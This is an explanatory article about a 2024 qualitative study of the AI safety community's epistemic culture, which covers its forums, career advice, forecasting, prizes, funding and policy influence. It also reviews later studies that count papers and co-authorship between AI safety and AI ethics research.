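# Klaudia Jaźwińska on the epistemic culture and field-building of AI safety

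## Who Klaudia Jaźwińska is and how the AI safety study was made

Klaudia Jaźwińska is a journalist and researcher at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism who studies the relationship between the journalism and technology industries. In April 2024, Jaźwińska and four co-authors, Shazeda Ahmed, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, published "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" in the online journal First Monday. It is a qualitative study of people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. The authors wanted to know how these people find one another, how they produce knowledge about a danger that lies mostly in the future, and how their ideas reach companies and governments.

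The authors write that in under a year, news coverage began to regularly discuss AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and that policy-makers on both sides of the Atlantic turned to this community for solutions. People who have to weigh the community's advice therefore have a reason to ask where it came from.

### Career

Jaźwińska trained as a journalist. The profile *Klaudia Jaźwińska* from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) lists a bachelor's degree in journalism and global studies from Lehigh University and two British master's degrees, completed as a Marshall Scholar. The first master's was in media and communications, with a focus on data and society, at the London School of Economics, and the other was in computational and data journalism at Cardiff University. Jaźwińska held an early-career post at CITP as an Emerging Scholar, and the AI safety study took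 shape there. Columbia Journalism Review's *Klaudia Jaźwińska* adds two affiliations from before the Tow Center: the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, at the Berkman Klein Center, and the Our Data Bodies project.

A computer science bibliography lists only three papers under *Klaudia Jazwinska* between 2021 and 2024: one on qualitative analysis for human-centred AI, one on how labour organisers in the US technology industry handle their privacy, and the AI safety study.

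At the Tow Center, Jaźwińska leads Platforms and Publishers, a project to help journalists and technologists understand how new technologies affect the practice and business of news, according to the Pulitzer Center's page *Klaudia Jaźwińska*. Columbia Journalism Review's *Tow Center* page lists two of her pieces from 2025: a long report with Peter Brown in May on how platforms and publishers are dealing with AI, and an article with Aisvarya Chandrasekar in August on why AI models are bad at verifying photographs. The tests of how accurately AI search tools cite news date from the same period.

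Jaźwińska has also continued to work with Ahmed, and their work has moved closer to journalism. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the AI safety field. Non-expert readers may take these people's views as the consensus. Ahmed says that Jaźwińska increasingly believes, based on their recent joint research, that this is a distortion.

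### The ideas behind the study

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good with given resources and act on them. It has its roots in utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained one of EA's early ideas, "earning to give", which means taking the best-paid job you can get and donating 10 per cent of the income, then gradually more. The hosts gave a typical EA comparison, in which deworming medicine in Kenya may do more for education than money for schooling does, because children sick with parasites cannot make much use of a school.

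Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, extends this kind of reasoning to people who do not yet exist. To use invented numbers, if the future could hold ten trillion people and a project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the project would save ten million lives in expectation, far more than most charities could. This result depends on counting possible people as fully as living ones and on being able to estimate a one-in-a-million change in risk. Critics dispute both assumptions. For those who accept the calculation, work on AI can easily outrank deworming.

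An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. The second part depends on a judgement about what that potential is, which people dispute heatedly. Émile Torres, who by their own account spent ten years inside these movements and now criticises them, told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that leading writers would count it as an existential catastrophe if humans never re-engineered themselves into a "post-human" species. Most people who hear the phrase "existential risk" don't have this in mind. Torres also grants that plenty of staff at the AI companies either reject that vision or don't know of it, so the definition doesn't reliably show what any given safety researcher wants.

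The risk in question usually involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, though, and the one Ahmed attributes to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is about outperforming humans at economically valuable work rather than matching human thought in general. Ahmed told UCLA DataX that some people see AGI as the way to solve all social problems, while others call it a "pseudoscientific fiction".

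Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human intentions or values. Ahmed told Overthink that researchers have to identify the relevant human values, encode them in the system, and then test whether the system still acts on them in different circumstances. In the standard example of failure, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up every resource it can reach, including people. It does this without malice, pursuing the goal its makers gave it in a way they could not predict.

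"AI safety" is the most ambiguous of these terms, because it can refer to an activity or to a group of people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the simplest account of the activity, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety research. They find that this account fits poorly with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk. It would include studies of hiring software that favours white men from elite universities and of wrongful arrests caused by mistaken face recognition matches. Ahmed uses both as examples of problems that people were working on well before a community named itself "AI safety". Such work is usually called AI ethics, which is research and advocacy concerned mainly with documented present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance.

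Commentators often set AI safety against AI ethics. The five authors report that framing without adopting it, and Ahmed told Overthink that the opposition "has never made sense to me", partly because many people who study AI's social and political effects would not describe their work as AI ethics. In the 2024 study, "AI safety" means a particular group, so findings about how that group behaves do not necessarily apply to everyone who tries to make AI systems safer.

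The authors call the group the "AI safety epistemic community". Citing Schopmans (2022), they define an epistemic community as one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The label is not pejorative, and it has precedent at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which is sympathetic to AI safety. Belfield, writing from the centre, had already applied the literature on epistemic communities to AI researchers in general in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He argued that their campaigns aimed at employers and governments sometimes worked because the researchers shared a coherent culture and had scarce skills, which gave them bargaining power.

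"Epistemic culture" comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared how particle physicists and molecular biologists establish facts. It means the practices, institutions and shared assumptions by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. Publishing is one such practice. Ahmed told Overthink that people in AI safety post research on web forums without peer review, and that others build on it very quickly because everyone feels the matter is urgent. A sociologist of knowledge would ask who reads those posts, what makes an argument persuasive there, and how an author earns a reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

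### From a funding boom to a journal article

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had for years met members of this community at academic and industry events on AI. They were close-knit and not especially mainstream. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire through the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed large sums to EA and longtermist causes through a grant-maker, the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix that this was why the group chose to write the paper. A community whose members already held well-placed jobs was about to get a great deal of money, and the researchers wanted to see what happened when the community's ideas spread into media and policy.

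FTX went bankrupt that year and the fund dissolved. Ahmed recalls asking the co-authors what the research would be worth if the whole community had disappeared by 2023. They answered that it would still help explain how AI hype cycles work, and how people come to build careers around a set of beliefs without much criticism of those beliefs. The community grew instead. Ahmed now describes the research as something like a contemporary history, written before people forget the episodes that made certain ideas seem normal.

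The First Monday paper began as one of two projects by the same five people, both described as in progress in a Princeton CITP seminar notice. One was on the epistemic culture of AI safety. The other was on the day-to-day work of people in alignment, and involved asking them what they do. Ahmed moves freely between the two projects in interviews, so some of the evidence mentioned there, such as the remark that most of the people interviewed were "very earnest", may come from the second project rather than the First Monday paper.

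A preprint titled "Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety" appeared on SSRN in November 2023. The journal version followed on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. In dblp's bibliographic listing, *First Monday, Volume 29*, Ahmed is the first author and Jaźwińska the second. Ahmed has done much of the public talking about the study, but the author list does not show who did which part, so the findings are best credited to all five.

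In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. As evidence, Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers of several papers in the issue had objected to naming power, or had found the papers too negative or too sweeping about people in the field. Reviewers do sometimes protect their own community, but a fair reviewer would also call a paper "too sweeping" if it overgeneralised, and an outsider cannot tell which happened without seeing the reviews.

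The editors used an unusual review process, which they said was meant to be supportive. They asked contributors for the feedback they had received elsewhere and had them review one another's papers. The other contributors included Torres and Timnit Gebru, whose paper ties the pursuit of AGI to eugenics. The AI safety community relies on its own members to judge its research, and one of the better-known accounts of that community was itself reviewed by people who largely shared a critical view of it. This doesn't make the description wrong, but publication in the issue isn't evidence that sceptical reviewers tested it.

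### Question, materials and limits

The authors asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices develop and maintain the AI safety epistemic community. They analysed four "core sites": online community-building through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for a research code, calls the study an ethnography (a close description of a group's life based on observation) and says the study's authors observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

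According to Ahmed's interviews, the group began its search for people who do AI safety work with the FTX Future Fund. Very early on, they also looked at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the EA movement whose job board sorts vacancies by cause. These were sensible places to begin in 2022, but they favour the part of the field closest to EA. A researcher at a technology company who had never applied for a grant or read an EA forum would be harder to find this way, and a study that starts from EA funding is likely to find EA at the centre of the field.

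The authors say they will not explore parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, because they want to give a rich description of one. That is reasonable for a first map, which is how they present the study, but it leaves no comparison group described in the same detail. Machine learning researchers in general post papers before review, and many academic fields have tight networks and a few dominant funders. A reader therefore cannot tell which habits are peculiar to AI safety and which are common to young, well-funded fields.

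Reading what people post, fund and recommend to newcomers can show that a practice exists, that certain organisations are linked, and that writers take particular assumptions for granted, but it cannot show how common a view is. When Ahmed presented the paper at Princeton, Molly Crockett asked whether this community had a culture of disclosing its funding, as researchers with tobacco money are expected to. Ahmed told Hendrix it was closer to the opposite, since some of the colleagues had seen forum posts suggesting that people not mention a project's connection to EA. Those posts are good evidence that some members thought concealment acceptable, but finding out how many did would take a survey or a systematic count.

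The same gap affects the paper's largest claim, that overlapping groups have merged into one coherent community. Shared forums, funders and reading lists support this claim. But Ahmed has met people who wear EA-branded clothing yet say they don't identify as effective altruists and just enjoy the company of people who do. He adds that not all of the interviewees were effective altruists or longtermists. People can evidently belong to the network without holding its beliefs, so these links are stronger evidence that people are in contact than that they agree.

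The authors write that understanding the AI safety community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims. This is true in a modest form, because someone who learns that a forecast came from people with the same starting assumptions has good reason to look for an outside check, though the forecast might still be correct. In interviews Ahmed goes further, describing the community's scenarios as speculative and telling Hendrix that policy-makers were giving in to a "manufactured urgency". That is a judgement about the risks themselves, which a study of forums, forecasts, papers and prizes could not have confirmed or refuted.

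## What the study found about recruitment, money and the framing of risk

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one AI safety epistemic community. Its members recruit and support one another, and they produce knowledge about AI's dangers. The paper argues that these activities reinforce each other and keep the community going. It opens with the example of an imaginary student to show how this works.

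The student is studying computer science at an American university and wonders about the ethics of the technology. A student group offers like-minded company and books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and online forums host debates about how AI will shape humanity's future. The student decides to make a career of reducing AI risk, joins a technology company that builds large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and spends free time on the same forums reading papers about how to make those models safer. The student notices only then that the community that shaped these choices is also changing how companies, universities, the media and policy-makers think about AI.

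The student was looking for company and then for work, and picked up the ideas through both. By the end, the student can also write the posts that the next student will read. The authors say the story approximates a very real path.

### Forums and career advice

*Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), the Science & Justice Research Center's notice for a talk by Ahmed, describes "field-building" as the community's own term. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines it as interventions aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community". This involves a lot of advertising. In December 2024, the EA Forum's listings under that topic included a summer research fellowship, an intensive course in machine learning safety, and openings at AI safety groups in Brussels, France and Hungary.

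The people who respond tend to come from a few disciplines. Ahmed told Overthink that the team kept meeting people who had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, and some who had studied philosophy. They started with blogs and moved on to a small canon of books: *Superintelligence*, William MacAskill's books on effective altruism and the far future, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ahmed thinks the community is less interdisciplinary than it is reputed to be, and accuses it of cherry-picking from philosophy and geopolitics.

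The careers organisation 80,000 Hours advises such readers to choose a job by considering how important a problem is, how tractable it is (whether extra work would make headway) and how neglected it is. Ahmed recalls that AI safety used to be considered neglected, on the grounds that everybody was working on ethics and nobody on existential risk. Ahmed thinks this has now reversed because so much money has come in. If so, by this method one more recruit adds less value than before, though a defender could reply that the problem has also become more important.

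Some members apply similar arithmetic to recruitment. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that bringing in two people like yourself doubles your impact. The writer thinks this is essentially true, but points out that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research the recruits were meant to do.

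Some people who arrive this way were first drawn by other causes. Ahmed draws on the work of Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student who distinguishes a "public" EA, concerned with causes such as animal welfare, from a "core" EA that holds more contestable beliefs, including that AI could kill everyone. Gleiberman sees the more palatable causes as a Trojan horse for the others. Ahmed is less sure how many recruits realise there is a distinction. Their understanding matters because someone who moves from animal welfare to AI after reading the arguments has changed their mind and need not have been tricked.

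*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that the study found a heavy reliance on trust and reputation in the field. This saves experts time but makes it hard for newcomers to judge a claim from a respected member, especially when the claim appears in a forum post that no outside reviewer has seen. People in the field have noticed this problem. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that members of reading groups may skim the texts and accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments. They may then choose a career based on that reading.

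### Forecasting

AI forecasters put dates and probabilities on events such as the arrival of AGI or a catastrophe caused by AI. The practice predates the FTX money. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) called forecasting a common feature of AI safety research, when the field had no independent conference.

A forecast reduces a long argument to a number, which can reach people who would never read the argument. This is part of why one member recommends forecasting in *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm*, a post on the EA Forum. The post suggests that forecasts from people with a strong short-range record could be good outreach to students, policy-makers and outside researchers, provided the forecasters' estimates of existential risk are "not-crazy (by longtermist EA lights)". But if members publicise forecasts only when they already roughly agree with them,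 the forecasts are no use as an independent check.

That was one person's proposal, and the community has also publicized forecasts that don't support its case. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, forecast threats to humanity. The superforecasters gave much lower estimates of catastrophic risk than the experts did. 80,000 Hours, whose job board directs people to AI safety work, published a long interview about the result, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

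It is hard to say which group to believe because forecasts of human extinction this century, unlike election forecasts, can't be checked in time to help anyone. A good record on short-range forecasts is some evidence of good judgement, but we don't know how far it carries over to long-range ones.

Forecasts still matter to the rest of the community. A student who expects AGI within five years has a reason to skip a doctorate and apply for a fellowship now, and a funder who thinks catastrophe is likely has a reason to pay for it.

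### Research papers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field from philosophical arguments about extinction, made by Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical agenda that named five problems engineers could work on. These were how to stop an AI system from doing damage on the way to its goal, how to stop it from scoring well without doing what its designers wanted, how to supervise it when people can check only some of its work, how to let it explore without dangerous mistakes, and how to keep it reliable in conditions unlike its training.

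A robot that knocks over a vase while fetching a cup is an example of the first problem, and people can work on any of these problems without believing that AI might cause human extinction. This made it much easier for ordinary computer scientists to join in. It also makes it hard to say who belongs to the community, because two people can work on the same problem for different reasons.

Some papers state the reason outright. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), a machine learning paper, has an appendix called an "X-Risk Sheet" on how the work might reduce existential risk. According to the sheet, automated forecasting could help legislatures, regulators and company managers make better decisions, which would make conflict less likely and so reduce the pressure to turn AI into a weapon. It also includes a caution that no single answer settles whether the work is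 relevant. Each step is plausible, but similar reasoning could connect almost any useful software to human survival.

Ahmed has a similar complaint about how the community presents its practical work. One example is watermarking, which hides a signal in a chatbot's text so that others can tell a machine wrote it. Ahmed isn't certain that it worked but calls it a valuable, bounded technical fix, and questions why it has to come with a "self aggrandizing hero narrative" about saving the future. Ahmed also says AI safety is so loosely defined that it is hard to point to specific wins.

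At least one part of the field now has a very strict standard of proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to pick an open problem "whose language already feels like home", and points them to a collection of relevant results that a computer has checked line by line. Readers can accept these proofs without trusting the author's reputation, but they still have to judge whether a theorem describes a real danger, which a computer can't check. *Math for AI safety* also lists mentoring programmes, institutes, meetings and grant-makers, so mathematicians who come for a problem also find a way into the community.

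### Prizes and the money behind them

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund funded organisations, research, media projects and individuals. The five authors say that many of these grants strengthened the EA and longtermist communities and increased their influence on how outsiders think about AI. Some of the money went to people with no obvious tie to either movement. Ahmed told Hendrix that computer science professors used it for course buyouts, which released them from a semester's teaching so they could do research. Ahmed says they saw it as just another grant and didn't look into the ideological project behind it. A buyout gets established academics working on the funder's questions without trying to change their opinions.

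Anyone can enter a prize competition, and the funder pays only for the work it likes. The paper's abstract and introduction list prizes as one of the four sites but don't name a contest. Two contests from 2022 and 2023 illustrate how prizes work.

In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its fundamental assumptions about the future of AI, or that a panel of superforecasters found informative. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* gave entrants three months. After FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's staff resigned, Beckstead added a personal note that the prizes would very probably never be paid, and encouraged entrants to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy, another large grant-maker, was planning for 2023.

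Open Philanthropy launched that contest in March 2023. Schukraft (2023), announcing the winners, explains that it was meant to find new considerations that could change the organisation's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The contest received 135 submissions and awarded prizes of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. The Future Fund's top prize would have been thirty times the largest of these. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters had been less worried than experts.

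The contest is to the funders' credit. Few institutions offer strangers money to change the institution's views, and Open Philanthropy paid for a result that gave some support to its critics. But the contest also defined useful criticism as an argument that changed the funder's estimate of a date or a probability. A critic who thought such estimates meaningless, or who thought work on wrongful arrests deserved the money more, would have had trouble entering.

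Prizes also link the other sites, since funders announce them on forums, the entries are research, and the questions often require forecasts. In a later competition, the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting asked for policy advice based on forecasts. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* reports that the competition drew five forecasts and 29 policy submissions. The judges had backgrounds in fields such as national security, energy and international affairs.

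The study describes the community as "still going strong" after the loss of its most extravagant donor, and its thesis suggests a reason. The forums, reading lists and career paths didn't belong to FTX, and people who already had jobs in companies and universities kept them. Beckstead's note gives a small example, in which one funder collapsed and another took on its entrants within months. Ahmed adds that several philanthropies and individual technology billionaires were also funding the work.

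Another explanation, which Ahmed also mentions, is that the community grew because the technology had visibly improved. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month that FTX went bankrupt. Ahmed calls the release a marketing stunt, but says that many sceptics on the fringes of the community suddenly became concerned about AI's risks. Both explanations are probably partly right, and a study of the community's own practices can't show how much each one contributed.

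### How the community frames risk

Ahmed describes the community as people who think about human flourishing centuries from now, and therefore about what could prevent it. Nobody can observe those centuries, so the community reasons from hypothetical scenarios such as Bostrom's paperclip machine. Its members also feel great urgency, which may seem odd when the future they worry about is so distant.

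If AGI arrives soon and its goals then determine the rest of history, the far future depends on the next few years. Someone who expects AGI to come late, or expects people to be able to correct its mistakes as they appear, has much less reason to rush.

The community's proposed remedy is alignment. In Ahmed's summary, its members believe AGI could bring a utopia if people manage to align it with human values. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* similarly says the study describes a culture focused mainly on a technical problem, where the machine that might destroy us could also bring unimaginable benefits. If the danger lies in the machine's goals, the people best placed to deal with it are those who can build machines, and the forums and job boards recruit mostly such people.

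Ahmed objects that this excludes other solutions from consideration. In Ahmed's view, the community accepts that companies will go on selling AI for every purpose and seldom asks where we could simply choose not to use it. Ahmed acknowledges that some members want to stop development altogether until proper safeguards exist, but said in 2024 that this group was not particularly well funded.

Rivalry between countries adds to the urgency. Ahmed, whose earlier research was on China, says people in AI safety argue that even a bad AGI would be better coming from the United States than from China. Ahmed also says they ignore authoritarian tendencies in democracies. According to the notes for an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Ahmed sees the field as a community propped up by a "spiral of reproduced urgency". Someone who believes AI is dangerous would say the urgency comes from the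 danger, which the study doesn't measure.

Ahmed would like the field's leading figures to say publicly what we stand to lose if they are wrong, and suggests that the losses would be money, time and careers. Longtermists reply that even a small chance of extinction outweighs a good deal of waste. That argument depends on probability estimates that nobody can yet score, but some predicted dates are close enough to check. In 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would say once that time was up. The first of those deadlines falls in 2027.

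The team's separate study of alignment workers had produced only preliminary findings by May 2025, according to the Science & Justice Research Center.

### How the ideas reach companies and governments

Jaźwińska and her co-authors say that because members of the AI safety community work across the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, they are sure to keep contributing to the global debate about AI. Career advice helps bring them into these fields. Ahmed told Overthink that the 80,000 Hours job board had come to include posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the UK government, all presented as ways to reduce existential risk.

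The community has also built its own institutions. Ahmed lists philanthropies, non-profits, think tanks and polling organisations, which produce figures on how many people believe AI will kill us all and pass them to the media and policy-makers. The community has also helped create grant pools of around $20 million at the National Science Foundation, the US government's research funder, so that the money reaches universities through a familiar channel. Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, told Hendrix that EA and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. When people ask whether this distorts the institutions involved, Ahmed says no, because the community is using them as they were designed to be used, as other interests always have.

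Independent work confirms that the language of extinction has reached governments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The warning came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The center also helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing and made large AI companies liable for harm.

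The study's explanation fits some of these cases better than others. The Center for AI Safety's part in the bill looks like the route the study describes, with an organisation from the community writing policy. But von der Leyen was quoting a public statement signed by some of the world's best-known computer scientists. A politician may repeat such a statement because eminent people signed it, regardless of who works in her office.

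This framing is also easier to get into a speech than into law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, found signs of the community's influence in a US Senate group's AI policy plan, which had a section on safeguarding against AI risks. But the plan made headlines for its focus on innovation.

The paper's section on public critique places the AI safety community alongside others worried about AI's harms, such as AI ethics. The wider discussion reviews criticisms of the field and argues that it remains influential despite them. If the thesis is right, we would expect this, because a community with its own forums, funders and career paths can continue without persuading its critics.

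Ahmed thinks the critics bear some responsibility too. Civil society advocates have told Ahmed that AI safety has a "monopoly on the future" because its proponents sold an idea of utopia so well. The advocates had been so busy describing present problems that they never offered a future anyone would want to live in.

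## How other research and the AI safety field have responded

Later researchers have mostly used the study's description of the AI safety epistemic community without testing it. The closest thing to a test comes from projects that count papers and co-authors, and one of them doesn't cite the study.

### Counting papers and collaborators

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, posted in December 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the 102,329 they collected from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

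Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of links that join people of the same kind, which they found to be 83.1 per cent. In an invented example of 100 collaborations, 47 are between two safety researchers, 36 are between two ethics researchers, and 17 are between one of each, so homophily is 83 per cent. Safety researchers take part in 64 of these collaborations, 47 of them (73 per cent) with one another. Ethics researchers take part in 53, 36 of them (68 per cent) with one another. These two percentages are close to the separate figures that Roytburg and Miller give for each field.

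If people had paired up without regard to field, only about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one field, so 83 per cent is far above chance. But specialists in most subjects write mainly with others in the same specialism, so a comparison with another pair of neighbouring fields would tell us more. The published figures are also consistent with a count that has only two camps, yet 51 per cent of the authors in the network had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left these people out of the headline figure or to have assigned each of them to one camp. If they left them out, the figure omits the people most likely to connect the fields.

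They also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors are on 58 per cent of the shortest paths from one field to the other. The figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect everybody, whatever they work on.

Roytburg and Miller had no outside funding and don't cite the study, so their result independently supports its picture of AI safety and AI ethics as communities that work largely apart. It doesn't test the study's main thesis, about how the AI safety community formed and what keeps it going. Someone who protects image classifiers from attack can count as a safety researcher in their network without ever having read Bostrom. The network also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out the forums where the study found much of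 the community's activity.

Co-authorship also can't show whether the two fields read each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for signs of this in 3,555 papers. They used a language model to score each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without really joining them, 59 tried to bridge the fields, and 32 confronted the other field.

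The authors describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they applied the label to any paper that scored low on both scales. Low scores don't necessarily indicate refusal, since someone writing about a single circuit inside a neural network may have no reason to bring up hiring discrimination. The scores are also somewhat unreliable. The authors' own ratings at first agreed only loosely with the model's, and the agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings.

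The comparison between the fields is more useful, since the study had no comparison group. About 40 per cent of safety papers referred to AI ethics at least once, while 25 per cent of ethics papers referred to AI safety. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely to reject the other field's framing outright (1.48 per cent against 0.34 per cent), and safety papers were more likely to try to connect the two fields. These numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that AI safety is the more closed field.

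Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers because safety researchers often publish outside journals, and they cite the study's 2023 preprint to justify this. Otherwise they cite the study as an example of the sociological work they leave to others. They call the existing sociological work on AI safety partial and say there is little such work on AI ethics.

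*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, relies on the study more heavily. They take from the preprint their description of a community with shared commitments, methods and funders, and the point that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, to find out whether safety research addresses harm to Black people. Among 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the abstract and none named Black communities. About 11 per cent mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

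Some of this follows from the definitions, because Silva and Oduro classified most research on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge this, and they added a check that doesn't depend on the classification. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in the vocabulary of safety.

Another of their results is awkward for the study's claim that fear of catastrophe holds the community together, because few of the safety papers deal with catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, deception by AI systems, or ways to contain a system that might be working against its operators. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training.

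Perhaps the community's members publish that work on forums and in company reports, which Silva and Oduro didn't count. Perhaps they see interpretability as protection against catastrophe but don't say so in their abstracts. Or perhaps many of the authors are machine learning researchers from outside the community who are working on a popular problem. A count based on titles and abstracts can't distinguish between these possibilities, but the last one would limit how much of today's safety research the study describes.

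### Arguments about what safety research should be

Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a single sentence from the study, which describes people in AI safety as generally wanting to prevent "catastrophic long-term events". They use it as evidence that researchers treat the field as being about future catastrophe, even when the official definitions cover every kind of harm. They favor the broad definition, arguing that it better explains why such varied projects belong together and would do more to reduce harm, because a field's boundaries affect which work gets funded and which experts governments consult.

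The sentence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five authors set out to study people concerned with existential risk. Those people would be expected to care about catastrophe, so their views show little about how everyone else uses the term "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini do have other evidence, including the AI Alignment Forum's own account of why it exists. But they say that questions about power and legitimacy mostly fall outside their broad definition, since these are not really about reducing harm. The five authors were asking similar questions about the community's influence.

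In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie complains that the study describes the community richly but sets no minimum standards for the community's research. The study did not aim to set any, and Navaie offers eight as an addition. They become stricter as more depends on a claim. Researchers would have to label an early idea as conjecture and disclose any conflict of interest. Before a claim could be used to justify releasing an AI system, an independent team would also have to try to break the result. Funders could pay for such attempts by setting aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets.

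Navaie also checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of its main claim. This is weak evidence, since one person read only ten papers. It fits the study's picture of a field that relies on trust, but it doesn't show that AI safety is worse than mainstream AI research, where Navaie says independent replications are also uncommon.

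Navaie credits the study with identifying "epistemic monoculture risks", but the phrase doesn't appear in the study's abstract or introduction and is best treated as Navaie's interpretation. Those sections describe a merged community, but people who share forums and funders may still argue constantly. In a monoculture, members would have to think so alike that a single mistake could spread through all of them.

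Tech Policy Press also slightly overstates the study's claims, citing it as describing a culture that drives much of today's AI research and policymaking. The authors claim only that the culture's members will continue to have a say in the debate.

### What people in the field said

The study got very little reaction on LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers post. Someone shared the abstract and introduction there and received one substantial comment, from a reader who found the text hard to follow and couldn't identify the main takeaway. The poster explained that it wasn't their paper. A third comment was about formatting, and nobody discussed the thesis.

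One quiet thread is too little evidence to conclude that a closed community is ignoring its observers. The reader may also have had a point, since LessWrong regulars already know that the people who post there also make forecasts, write safety papers and enter prize competitions.

Transformer discussed the subject much more fully in its article on AI safety's insularity, which covers many of the same topics without mentioning the study. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), as the article discloses, so the criticism comes from a publication inside the network it describes.

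The study's interviewees had good reasons for working outside universities. Until recently, most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe concern. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in this field. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. AI companies have the computing power, but a former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff checking research papers for anything unflattering. A non-profit funded by donors who worry about AI can avoid the problems of both universities and companies.

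This way of working also has drawbacks. Researchers and funders live and work in the same few places, mainly London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and often share friends, homes and partners. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. The community also still has gatekeeping, even though it has moved away from journals. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn existing members' trust, and doing alignment research for a living isn't enough.

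David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that non-academic safety researchers gave for staying away from the usual machine learning conferences. They said they were too busy, didn't know how to write papers for them, or were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last reason is the one we would expect from the study.

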